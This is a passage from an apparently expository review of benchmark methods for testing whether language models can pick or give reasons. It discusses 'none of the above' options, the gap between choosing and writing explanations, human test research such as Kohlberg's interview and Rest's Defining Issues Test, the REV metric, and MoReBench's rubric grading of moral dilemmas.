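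Other studies also found large drops. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, report that models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on MMLU when the right answer was always "None of the other answers". Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same change to questions from medical exams and kept 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 63 correct answers to 57, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions need the same clinical reasoning, so a drop suggests that models were matching patterns.

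Accuracy drops less when the new option is only sometimes right. In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) replaced a random option with "None of the above", so it was right about as often as any other option. The average accuracy of 18 models fell by about 12 points, from 71% to 59%. Two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output lost only 7 to 8 points.

This is less of a disagreement than it seems. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU both ways. They averaged 73.8% on the original questions, 35.0% when "None of the above" was the right answer and 67.4% when it replaced a distractor. If it were right on a quarter of the items, these models would average:

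0.25 × 35.0% + 0.75 × 67.4% ≈ 59.3%

That would be a drop of about 14 points, close to what Elhady and colleagues found.

### Missing knowledge or dislike of the option?

A model might be able to tell that every listed answer is wrong and still not pick "None of the above". Test writers often include that option as filler, and models may have learned that it is rarely correct. On a test where it is always correct, a model could score 0% by never picking it or 100% by always picking it, regardless of whether it can tell that the other answers are wrong.

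Some models clearly do avoid this option. In the study by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Missing knowledge alone can't explain a score that low. Students have trouble with this option too. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when it was the right answer.

Training results are further evidence that models avoid "None of the above". Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included this option, sometimes as the right answer and sometimes as a distractor. Compared with a version trained without such questions, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the option was right and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a distractor. The two versions scored almost the same on ordinary questions, 63.6% and 63.2%, so the extra training probably added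 little knowledge of the subjects. The version without the extra training had avoided "None of the above", which let it eliminate one wrong answer without knowing the subject whenever that option was a distractor.

Raman and colleagues tried to prevent such preferences from affecting their results. They made "No other option is correct" the right answer in 1/*k* of the items and used it to replace a distractor in the rest, so always picking it or always avoiding it would gain nothing overall. When reasoning models answered freely first and then chose from these lists, most scored 2 to 15 points lower than on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. Raman and colleagues also checked whether the new option was an attractive distractor. It wasn't for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which avoided it 94% of the time when it was wrong. But the model chose it only 58% of the time when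 it was right, as one would expect if it were biased against the option.

The wording of the instructions matters too. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from math questions and let models abstain, with a penalty for picking any of the remaining options. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly every time in the original version. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 31.2% of the time. When the prompt also told it to abstain if no option was valid, this fell to 9.1%. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so much of its original failure came from how it interpreted the task. The size of the penalty made almost no difference.

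Still, clear instructions didn't eliminate the problem. With the same prompt, GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% of the time. GPT-5-mini picked one on 12.8% of the math questions and 42.2% of a smaller set from many subjects. Kim and Jung warn against comparing the two sets closely, but Tam and colleagues also found small drops in mathematics and large ones in subjects such as business ethics. They suggest that a model doing math works out the answer first and then looks for it among the options, whereas in business ethics it has to weigh the options against each other. If so, models depend most on the options when the answer is a matter of judgment, as it often is in questions about reasons.

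Models of similar strength can also differ widely in how often they choose "none of the above". *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) included selection problems with no solution, for which that was the right answer. GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. No model chose it when a solution existed. A difference that large probably reflects how readily each model picks that option, as well as its ability to solve the problems.

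### Why "none of the above" suits reasons poorly

Replacing the right option catches models that settle for the nearest one, but it also rewards elimination. In the altered nurse item, a model can reject the busy nurse, the badly timed call and the phone bill, and choose "None of these is the reason" without identifying privacy as the reason. The weaker the distractors, the easier this is. *RealFin* (2026) addressed this problem in finance questions that lacked necessary information. It scored whether a model chose "none of the above" separately from whether its explanation identified what was missing, because a correct choice could be luck.

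Some reasons are also better than others. In the harder version of the nurse item, one distractor was that the hospital would lose business if it became known for talking. That is clearly not the best reason when privacy is also an option, but if privacy is removed, a model could fairly answer that losing business is *a* reason and be marked wrong. To avoid this problem, Elhady and colleagues left questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers unchanged. Such questions made up about 20% of MMLU and would probably be more common on a test of reasons.

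### Answers with reasons attached

The comparison between free answers and multiple choice also leaves out most of the questions that a test of reasons would contain. Raman and colleagues used some questions that ask for both an answer and a reason, such as whether a state court should look to state or federal law, and why. Their program couldn't grade a written reason, so they scored these questions only in formats where the model saw the options. The gap of 30 to 40 points comes from questions with short, easily checked answers, and may be larger or smaller for questions that ask for reasons.

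There is some reason to expect a larger benefit from visible options. If two of the four options say "state law" and two say "federal law", each with a different reason, a model that always knows which law applies, but never why, can rule out two options and guess between the others. On average, it will get 50% right and a corrected score of 0.33 without understanding any of the reasons. The model can also work backwards from each listed reason. But if a test's wrong reasons were all close to the truth, the model could eliminate few options.

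Wrong choices are also hard to interpret. According to a later summary of *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made. For example, a model that answers that the nurse refused because nurses are busy may have reached a different reason that wasn't on the list.

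## Does picking a reason go with being able to give one?

A few datasets ask models both to pick an explanation from a set of options and to write one without any. Their results are evidence about whether giving a reason is harder than picking one and, separately, whether the two tasks measure different abilities.

Suppose ten models all score 40 points lower when they write reasons than when they pick them. Writing is harder, but a model's multiple-choice score still predicts its written score perfectly, so the easier test could replace the harder one. If instead the average scores were equal but the models best at picking reasons were mediocre at writing them, multiple choice would be a poor guide to whether a model can give reasons, even though neither task is harder. A drop in the average therefore supports only the claim that writing is harder. To test whether picking a reason goes with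 being able to give one, we need to know whether the same models do well at both tasks, or whether a model gives good reasons on the same items where it picks them.

### A large drop in the average

*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) introduced ART, a test about what happened between two events. In one item, someone's wife has a public holiday off, and the couple later spends a relaxing evening on the couch. In the multiple-choice version, a model chooses between the explanation that they spent the day cycling at a lake and the explanation that they had no time to do anything. In the written version, the model writes its own explanation.

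In a second dataset, e-CARE, the model also chooses between two options, picking the more likely cause of an event. *Less Likely Brainstorming* (2023) describes the dataset's original writing task as explaining a causal fact. For example, a model might pick a hot copper pan as the cause of a burn, and in the writing task it would have to say that copper conducts heat well.

Salimi, Qeysarbeigi and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, gave both datasets to eight language models, ranging from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash down to Qwen-3.5-2B, which has only about two billion parameters. They used 50 records per dataset and took three answers to each. The models answered both directly and after reasoning step by step, and the averages below combine the two. (The average for picking on ART also seems to include a system that can't write, but leaving it out changes the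 figure by only 0.1 points.)

| | Picking | Picking, corrected for guessing | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 84.5% | 0.69 | 38.2% |
| e-CARE | 82.8% | 0.66 | 47.5% |

Some of the gap comes from lucky guesses, which are common when there are only two options. Correcting for guessing shrinks it from 46 points to 31 on ART and from 35 to 18 on e-CARE.

The grading probably explains much of what remains. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each written explanation with a single reference explanation. It was told to accept paraphrases but to give zero to any explanation that named a different cause. If the reference says that the couple went cycling, a model that writes that they spent the day hiking gets no credit, though hiking explains a quiet evening just as well. A rubric could accept both answers. Salimi, Qeysarbeigi and colleagues looked over samples of the grades and revised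 the grading model's instructions, but didn't measure its accuracy systematically.

The e-CARE questions may differ in content as well as format. Picking the cause of a burn is a different task from explaining why copper burns people, and a model could easily do one without the other.

### When writing scores higher than picking

*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), an earlier survey of research on this kind of reasoning, found nearly opposite results on the same two datasets. It tested 11 models and scored their written explanations for validity instead of agreement with a reference. On ART, GPT-4o picked the right explanation 87.2% of the time and wrote a valid one 93.0% of the time. On e-CARE, the figures were 87.4% and 95.6%. In direct comparisons on ART, its explanations beat the human-written reference 67.6% of the time.

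The two papers tested different models and graded explanations differently. But GPT-4o is unlikely to have been so much better at explaining everyday events than the models of late 2026. More likely, many of the explanations that scored zero in *AbductionBench* were reasonable. A validity check can also be too lenient, since a vague explanation may be valid without being very good.

People also do slightly better at writing by this kind of measure. In the original study of ART, they wrote a valid explanation 96% of the time and picked the intended one 91.4% of the time. The best models of 2019 scored 45% at writing and 68.9% at picking, and *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* concludes that writing was much harder for them. But there were only two options to pick from, and correcting for guessing lowers the 68.9% to 38%, which is below the 45% for writing. So the evidence that giving a reason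 is harder than picking one is weaker than the raw averages suggest, at least for short everyday stories.

The gap is clearer in medical diagnosis. *Wiring the 'Why'* includes DDXPlus, a dataset of patients whose symptoms a model has to explain. GPT-5.4 had the right diagnosis in its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked a supplied list, and 63.0% of the time when it had to name three diagnoses itself. The measure is similar in both formats, and alternative wordings are less of a problem because diseases have fairly definite names, though the strict matching may still have rejected some near misses.

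### Are the best pickers also the best writers?

The survey's scores also allow a check of the second claim. One can rank its 11 models by how well they pick, rank them again by how well they write, and compare the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation does this. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, apart from a small correction for ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

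A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. On ART, the squared differences add up to 30, so ρ is 1 − 180/1320, or 0.86. The last column below covers only the six models whose picking score on ART was above 80%.

| Dataset | Highest score, picking | Highest score, writing | ρ, all 11 models | ρ, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 87.2% | 94.0% | 0.86 | 0.38 |
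| e-CARE | 88.0% | 95.6% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| DDXPlus, top three | 98.7% | 63.0% | 0.92 | 0.81 |

DDXPlus has the largest drop from picking to writing, but also the closest agreement between the rankings. Naming a disease is much harder than finding it on a list, but mostly the same models do well at both. The drop in this dataset is therefore not proof of a separate ability.

However, the high correlations may have little to do with explanations. The 11 models range from Qwen2.5 3B to GPT-5.4, and big models tend to beat small ones at nearly everything. If picking explanations on ART had a special link with writing them, the ranking for picking on ART should predict writing on ART better than it predicts unrelated kinds of writing. But its correlation with writing on ART is 0.86, slightly lower than its correlations with naming diagnoses (0.89) and with AbductionRules (0.88), where models supply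 the missing premise in a set of formal rules.

Restricting the comparison to stronger models removes much of the effect of size, and on ART the correlation falls to 0.38. But these six models' scores span only about five points at picking reasons and four at writing them, so small errors could easily change their ranking. The low correlation is consistent with either a weak link between the two abilities or a strong link obscured by random error.

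Some similarly sized models differ more at picking explanations than at writing them. On ART, Qwen2.5 7B picked the right explanation 75.8% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 64.2%, but they wrote valid ones about equally often (73.0% and 74.0%). The choice of measure matters too. GPT-4o tied for first at picking on ART but ranked sixth by how often its explanations beat the human reference. Chandak and colleagues also found that rankings can change when models write their own answers.

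The newer models in *AbductionBench* show similar differences, though 50 records are too few to rank models with close scores. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error from the choice of records alone is about 7 points. On e-CARE, Qwen-3.5-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B scored almost the same at picking a reason (87.3% and 85.3%) but very differently at writing one (52.7% and 28.7%). Part of that difference may come from the prompts, since Qwen's scores are with step-by-step reasoning and Gemma's are without it.

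Another comparison uses UNcommonsense, in which models write explanations for unusual outcomes of everyday situations. The four models best at picking a reason on ART when answering directly were Gemini-3.8-Flash, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen-3.5-27B and GPT-5.6-Luna, in that order. Of these four, GPT-5.6-Luna came first on UNcommonsense and Gemma-4-31B came last. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.6. The tests differ in their stories as well as their format, so this is only weak evidence that the format matters.

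### When the same change helps one and hurts the other

Another way to find out whether two tests measure the same ability is to change something about the models, such as having them reason step by step, and see whether both scores move together. In *AbductionBench*, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy at picking reasons on ART for seven of the eight models, with Qwen-3.5-4B improving from 71.3% to 87.3%. On UNcommonsense, it lowered the scores for written reasons for seven models and left the eighth unchanged. Qwen-3.5-2B fell from 34.7% to 18.7%.

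This suggests that the two tasks make different demands. With two options, a model can use the extra steps to compare each with the story, but without options, it may abandon a good first idea. The result could also have more ordinary causes. The smaller Qwen models often failed to follow the instructions for step-by-step answers, and their scores cover only the answers they completed. Longer reasoning might also lead a model to an explanation that is sensible but differs from the reference.

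The most extreme case is Jev, a commercial decision system from TypeSafe AI. It takes a question with fixed options and returns a choice and a set of probabilities, but no text. Jev scored 86.7% on ART and 88.0% on e-CARE, where only two of 16 language model results were higher. So on both tests, a system that can't state any reason picked explanations about as well as good language models.

Jev's high score shows that a model can pick reasons well without being able to write them, but it doesn't show that Jev lacks the knowledge needed to write them. TypeSafe AI hasn't published Jev's architecture, so nobody outside the company can say what it would write if it could. Jev also did much worse when the evidence was long. On a set of detective stories called True Detective, it named the culprit 36.0% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the best language model. Short stories with two options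 may be the kind of test that requires the least of a model that only picks answers.

### Checking one item at a time

Rankings compare models by their overall scores, so they don't show whether a model picks the right explanation and writes a good one on the same items. A model might pick correctly on one half of the items, write good explanations mostly on the other half, and still rank in the same place on both tests. To check for this, a tester would record for every item whether the model picked correctly and whether it wrote a good explanation.

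Suppose a model picks the correct option on 84 of 100 items and writes a good explanation on 38. If the two successes are unrelated, it should do both on about 32 items (0.84 × 38) and write a good explanation but pick the wrong option on about 6. If it can recognize every reason it can explain, it should do both on all 38. These two possibilities differ by only about six items in 100, or three in a sample of 50, so an easy multiple-choice test makes them hard to tell apart. Harder distractors would produce more wrong picks and make the comparison much more informative.

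In a related comparison, Kawabata and Sugawara found that InstructGPT was no better at identifying reasons on questions it had answered correctly, but both of their tasks were multiple choice. Neither paper on ART and e-CARE gives item-by-item figures. Salimi, Qeysarbeigi and colleagues plan to release all of the models' outputs, and others could then work out those figures if both formats used the same records.

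Their examples include responses in which the model's reasoning doesn't match its answer. In one detective story, GPT-5.6-Luna wrote that the actual murderer was a likely suspect, then chose a different man. In another, Gemini-3.8-Flash chose the right suspect, although the final step of its reasoning was only about the wrong one. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such mismatches happen.

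### What tests of people show

Education researchers have worried about the same two claims for decades. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) describes an experiment with 199 eighth-graders, who took tests of mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension in three formats. They wrote answers to some items, chose answers to others in the usual way, and on the rest crossed out the options they thought were wrong. The experiment tested whether the formats measured the same thing, apart from differences in difficulty and random error. It found little sign that the format mattered in mathematics, but weak evidence that written answers to verbal items measured something different.

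Random error complicates such comparisons because even two tests of exactly the same ability won't correlate perfectly if their scores are noisy. Researchers therefore divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, which measure how consistent their scores are:

corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

If multiple-choice and written scores correlate at 0.60, and their reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.60, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.82. Written tests often have low reliability because they contain few questions and graders disagree. On American Advanced Placement exams, multiple-choice scores have predicted written scores better than the written answers predicted one another.

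In 2003, the education researcher Michael Rodriguez combined 56 correlations, corrected in this way, from 29 studies. The average was close to 1 when both formats used the same question. It was lower when the questions differed, especially when the written items were essays, so e-CARE's change of question is a concern. The human evidence is also strongest for short answers and weakest for essays, which are closer to what we mean by giving a reason.

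Even when scores on the two formats correlate highly, some groups can do relatively better on one format than the other. Shear's *Gender Bias in Test Item Formats* found that on the international PISA tests of mathematics and reading, 15-year-old boys in the United States did relatively better on multiple-choice items and girls on written ones. The pattern held in many other places. Model families could differ in a similar way. On ART, Llama 3.1 models did better at writing relative to picking than Qwen2.5 models of about the same size.

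### Recognizing and giving moral reasons

Most of these school tests ask for answers, but moral psychologists have compared picking reasons with giving them. In Lawrence Kohlberg's moral judgment interview, a person hears a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife when he can't afford to buy it. The interviewer asks what the man should do and why. Trained scorers then assign the person's reasons to stages, from avoiding punishment to applying general principles of justice.

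James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s as a quicker alternative. Instead of giving reasons, people read 12 considerations for each dilemma, rate their importance and rank the top four. The first choice earns 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, so the six dilemmas are worth 60 points. The main score is the share of points that goes to principled considerations:

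P = 100 × (points for principled considerations) / 60

Rest anticipated one problem with reason-selection items, which is that people might choose whatever sounds most impressive. He added considerations that sound lofty but mean nothing, and discarded the results of anyone who ranked too many of them highly. Few tests for language models include a similar check.

People generally look more advanced on Rest's test than in Kohlberg's interview. Reasons of the most principled kind are rare in interviews, yet on Rest's test adults typically give such considerations about 40% of their points. Ranking at random would also give them some points, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the difference fits the common experience that many people can recognize a good argument they would never have thought of.

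The two tests also rank people somewhat similarly. Correlations reached about 0.7 in samples that mixed ages and levels of education, and were lower among people of similar background. The correlations between picking and writing on ART fell similarly when the weaker models were excluded.

People can also recognize a principled reason without accepting it. In a 1983 experiment, Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked students to take Rest's test again, answering as a left-wing radical would. Conservative and moderate students scored higher the second time. They evidently knew which considerations a radical would choose, though they hadn't chosen them when answering for themselves. Language models are very good at answering as somebody else, so this problem could be worse for them.

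Kumar Tanmay and colleagues gave the Defining Issues Test to language models in 2023. GPT-3 did no better than random ranking, while GPT-4 scored about as high as a typical graduate student, though the models were inconsistent from one dilemma to another. A person's score is moderate evidence of what they would say in an interview, but the research linking the two tests involved only people, so it is hard to know what to infer from GPT-4's score. Scored interviews with the same models would help, but the dilemmas would have to be new, because the story of the stolen drug appears in many textbooks, often with sample answers for each stage.

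### Why the human link may not hold for models

People who do well on multiple-choice questions also tend to do well on written ones, partly because studying a subject improves both skills. A student who studies chemistry for a year gets better at choosing the right answer and at writing one. Some students practice test-taking tricks, but few spend thousands of hours learning to choose among options on a subject they can't discuss.

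Training can improve one of a model's skills without improving related ones. Niven and Kao's BERT learned to choose between warrants but could not write an argument, and training made UnifiedQA-v2 3B better at choosing answers but worse at choosing the reasons for them. In a population that includes systems like these, a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of whether a system can give a reason.

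General-purpose language models are closer to the students. They learn mainly by predicting text, which contains both explanations and reactions to explanations, so one would expect the two abilities to grow together as models improve. The rankings of the 11 models are consistent with that. But people who can write a good reason can almost always recognize it in a list, and this may not be true of models. A model that has learned to produce the usual explanation for a familiar kind of event may still choose wrongly between two unusual ones, and the strong models in *Wiring the 'Why'* scored higher at writing valid explanations than at picking them.

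The link could also weaken once developers start to rely on it. A company that wanted a high score on a multiple-choice test of reasons could train its model on thousands of similar items and raise the score without improving the reasons the model writes. A correlation measured before that training might not hold for the new model, so anyone using multiple choice as a substitute for written reasons would have to keep checking one against the other.

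## Can reasons written in a model's own words be graded fairly?

When a model writes its own reason, it gets no help from a list of options, but someone has to decide whether the reason is good. A tester can check the reason against a rubric or compare it with a gold explanation (one that a person wrote in advance as a reference). A tester can also measure how much the reason adds to the answer it is supposed to explain. The same reason can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

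### Comparing a reason with a reference

A strict grader may reject a good reason because it differs from the reference answer, as in *AbductionBench*. If the reference answer for the nurse's refusal is the man's privacy, a model gets no credit for writing that people would avoid hospitals if staff told callers who was there. Several reference answers would help, though nobody can list every good reason in advance.

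The human-written reasons used as a reference may also be poor. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) measured how much information reasons add to answers in four datasets of human-written reasons. In CoS-E, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the human-written reasons averaged 0.24, while reasons written by a model given the right answers averaged 0.41. In e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, the human-written reasons averaged only 0.08. Most of them followed a template such as "A implies B", so a model could match them perfectly while hardly giving reasons.

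### Does the reason add anything to the answer?

The measure that Chen and colleagues used, also called REV, compares a reason with an empty restatement, which combines the question and the answer into a sentence without explaining anything. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the restatement is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. One small language model sees only the restatement and assigns a probability to the answer. Another sees the restatement and the reason. If *y* is the answer, *b* the restatement and *r* the reason, then:

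REV = log P(y | r, b) − log P(y | b)

A positive score means the reason adds new support for the answer. A score of zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it points to a different answer.

In the nurse's case, the question could be whether the nurse should tell the caller, and the answer "no". The restatement is then "The nurse should not tell the caller." Suppose a model that sees only this sentence gives "no" a probability of 0.60. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, three possible reasons might score like this:

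| Reason | Probability of "no" | REV |
|---|---|---|
| Because it would be wrong to tell | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| His stay is private, and he hasn't agreed to let the caller know | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| He has asked the nurse to tell this caller | 0.20 | −1.10 |

The reason "Because it would be wrong to tell" leaks the answer without explaining it. Older measures tend to give high scores to such reasons, because they compare how often a model predicts the answer with and without the reason, and a leaked answer is easier to predict. One of these measures, leakage-adjusted simulatability, is meant to correct for leaks by averaging separately over reasons that leak the answer and reasons that don't, but Chen and colleagues found that it still gave high scores to empty restatements.

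REV subtracts the support that a written reason gives an answer just by repeating that answer, which makes it the free-form counterpart of a choices-only baseline.

To compare REV with human judgment, Chen and colleagues had crowd workers rate explanations of 230 answers to everyday questions. The explanations came from four sources, one human and three automated. REV scores put the sources in the same order as the workers' ratings, while two older measures reversed the bottom two.

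REV depends on the weakness of the models that compute it. Since no probability can exceed 1, a reason's score can't exceed −log P(y | b). If the model could always find the answer in the restatement, every reason would therefore score about zero. On ECQA, another set of everyday questions, human-written reasons averaged 0.79. If the logarithms are natural, the model typically gave the right answer a probability of at most 45%, even though the restatement contained it. Some of a reason's score might therefore come from helping the model identify which words in the restatement are the answer. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by testing sentences that mentioned the answer without explaining it, and these got low scores.

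A bigger limitation is that REV doesn't check whether a reason is true. Chen and colleagues also used REV to score the reasoning that two older models, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, wrote before answering everyday questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their reasoning scored about the same (0.92 and 0.99). Reasoning for wrong answers also scored about as well as reasoning for right ones. In the nurse's case, a model could invent a law against talking to callers and get a high score.

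### Moral dilemmas with 23,000 criteria

A grader with a rubric can give credit for several different reasons and take points off for bad ones. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to 1,000 moral dilemmas, with 23,018 criteria from 53 experts in moral philosophy. In some, a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to decide what to do. Many of the dilemmas have no single right answer, so the criteria are mostly about the reasoning.

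In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to push on to the summit and collect medical data, although a climber named Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness. An expert wrote 20 criteria for grading responses to this dilemma, the minimum number required, and gave each a weight from −3 to 3. A response earns 3 points for explaining that turning back could jeopardize a treatment that might save lives, and 2 for identifying Alex as the strongest climber. It loses 3 for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a friend. For every dilemma, a second expert reviewed the criteria and could change them.

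The experts' instructions set two requirements that can conflict. Criteria should be general enough that most good responses would meet them, but also "highly specific" to the case. The fact that Alex is the strongest climber is specific to the case, but a good response could easily leave it out.

A model judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. A criterion with a positive weight counts as satisfied if the response meets it, and one with a negative weight if the response avoids it. Ignoring the minus signs when adding up weights:

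score = 100 × (weight of satisfied criteria) / (weight of all criteria)

(The paper prints a different formula, but this one fits its description and results.) An empty response would score 12 on the expedition dilemma and about 10 overall, because it gives no bad advice.

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 500 of the dilemmas. The models' final answers scored 72 on average. They satisfied 85% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 65% of those about how considerations bear on each other and on the conclusion. Scores on mathematics and programming tests poorly predicted scores on the dilemmas.

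Chiu and colleagues also graded the reasoning that models wrote before answering, or a summary of it where the developer didn't release the original. This reasoning scored 55 on average, and the largest model in a family never scored highest. The researchers suggest that smaller models spell out more steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. If so, the scores partly measure how much a model writes.

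To correct for this, they divided each model's score by its average length in thousands of characters. Claude Sonnet 4's final answers scored lowest of any model's before the correction (63.4) and highest after it (30.6). The correction seems far too strong, because a model that doubles its length must also double its original score to keep the same corrected score, which is impossible if it started above 50.

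### Can models list what they leave out?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these results understate what models can do. An answer to a dilemma usually follows one line of argument, and leaving out a consideration doesn't show that the model is unaware of it. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics, as the experts had. A model judge then checked whether the point of each human criterion appeared anywhere in the model's rubric. The table shows the results on 100 dilemmas, alongside the models' scores for ordinary answers to the same dilemmas.

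| Model | Share of human criteria captured, by weight | Score for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. But one small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing rubrics, although its ordinary answers scored 18 points lower. This suggests that writing a rubric hardly tests what makes the larger models' answers better.

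Part of the difference may be the ability to weigh considerations. A model can list Alex's health, the value of the research and the team's reputation without knowing which matters most. Zhu and Lazar distinguish the knowledge needed for a rubric from the ability to organize it into a sound argument. A list may be enough to show that a model has the knowledge, but it is poor evidence of that ability.

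The lists may also get credit for being long and general. In one sample of dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, compared with the experts' 23. Some human criteria, such as stating a clear conclusion, would match an item on almost any list. A simple control would compare each model's rubric with the human rubric for a *different* dilemma. Like a choices-only baseline, this would show how much credit a model can get without dealing with the case. Zhu and Lazar report no such control. When they compared the wording of the rubrics by computer, only 54% of the human points had a close match in the models' rubrics, though two criteria can make the same point in different words.

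Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared in only one of the two rubrics. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, they found 5,748 only in a model's rubric and 2,542 only in the experts'. They had chosen dilemmas where the experts seemed likely to have the most unique points. However, 2,559 of the models' extra points were about framing and practical judgment, such as linking the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting next steps. Without that category, the ratio of model-only to expert-only points falls from 2.3 to 1.6.

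Some of the points models missed were important. In one case, a journalist must decide whether to write about a beloved band after credible allegations against its singer. GPT-5.4's rubric left out the experts' point that the other members may be blameless, though it included a fact the experts' rubric left out, that the investigation was still going on.

### Rewriting the criteria

According to Zhu and Lazar, models also lose points because of how the experts worded their criteria. They found 5,181 pairs in which a human criterion and a model's criterion made roughly the same point, and graded the same response against both. The responses met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the models'. In one dilemma, a student wants to bring a German shepherd to college. The response got credit for considering whether campus life would suit the dog, but failed a human criterion about "honestly"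 assessing whether a small dormitory room was suitable and humane.

They then had GPT-5.4 check whether all 11,450 human criteria for the 500 public dilemmas followed the benchmark's rule that most good responses should meet each criterion. GPT-5.4 proposed a new version of each criterion it flagged as breaking the rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro either accepted that version or replaced it. This changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

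The 44% depends heavily on the choice of judge. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three models that Zhu and Lazar compared. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, only 23.8% of the human criteria broke the rule according to all three models. That is still much more than the 5.8% for criteria written by models, so the experts' criteria are probably narrower. But the check covered only whether criteria followed the instruction to be general, and the experts were also following the instruction to be highly specific.

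The rewriting sometimes changed a criterion's meaning as well as its wording. In a dilemma about whether to take medication a therapist recommends, one criterion was originally about the bad precedent of habitually ignoring the therapist's advice. The new version is about the significance of the recommendation given the patient's worsening condition, and doesn't mention precedent. A response can satisfy the new criterion without giving the reason the expert had in mind.

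Nearly all the improvement came from the rewritten criteria. On those, the scores of five models, including two small ones, rose from 52–59% to 94–97%. Criteria that almost every response meets don't help much in distinguishing which models grasp the reasons. Zhu and Lazar make a good case that the original rubrics penalized some reasonable answers, but we can't determine from the 18.4-point improvement how much of the penalty was unfair.

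### Is it only the language of morality?

Graders can also be too generous to responses that sound wise. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used Kohlberg's stages of moral development to grade 13 models' explanations in response to six classic dilemmas, including the one about stealing a drug. Some prompts only presented the dilemma, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and others told the model to answer as a moral philosopher. Model judges assigned each of more than 600 responses a stage from 1 to 6.

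The judges put 86% of the responses in the two highest stages, compared with the roughly 20% of human responses that Kasat and colleagues estimate belong there. The models' average stages ranged from 5.0 to 6.0, and even Ministral 8B, the smallest model with a stated size, averaged 5.2. The choice of prompt made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning but not the reasoning itself, an effect they call "moral ventriloquism".

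Their most direct evidence is that GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B often justified their choices with high-stage principles, while the choices themselves seemed to fit stages 3 and 4. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. One person might steal the drug out of loyalty to his wife and another because he thinks life matters more than property.

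The other evidence is also weaker than the label suggests. Models' reasons may differ from the average adult's, but so do a moral philosopher's. A model could reach the same stage on every dilemma while giving different reasons, such as the value of life in one case and the duty to keep promises in another. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may be circular, because developers train models to use the kind of language that earns a high stage. They also had no human graders to check the judges.

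The study does show that these stages are a poor way to tell models apart, and it gives some reason to suspect that judges reward impressive language. A tester could check for this by borrowing Rest's idea of meaningless considerations and giving the judges responses full of moral vocabulary that never explain why anyone should do anything.

### When a good answer gets a low score

A forced-choice test can overstate a model's grasp of reasons by crediting it for one it couldn't have produced, while a free-form test can understate it because the model may know a reason and not mention it. Some of the best evidence that free-form tests understate comes from people. Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, reasoning as a trained philosopher would. One group's arguments scored 53 on average, and a second group's arguments for the opposite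 conclusions scored 55.

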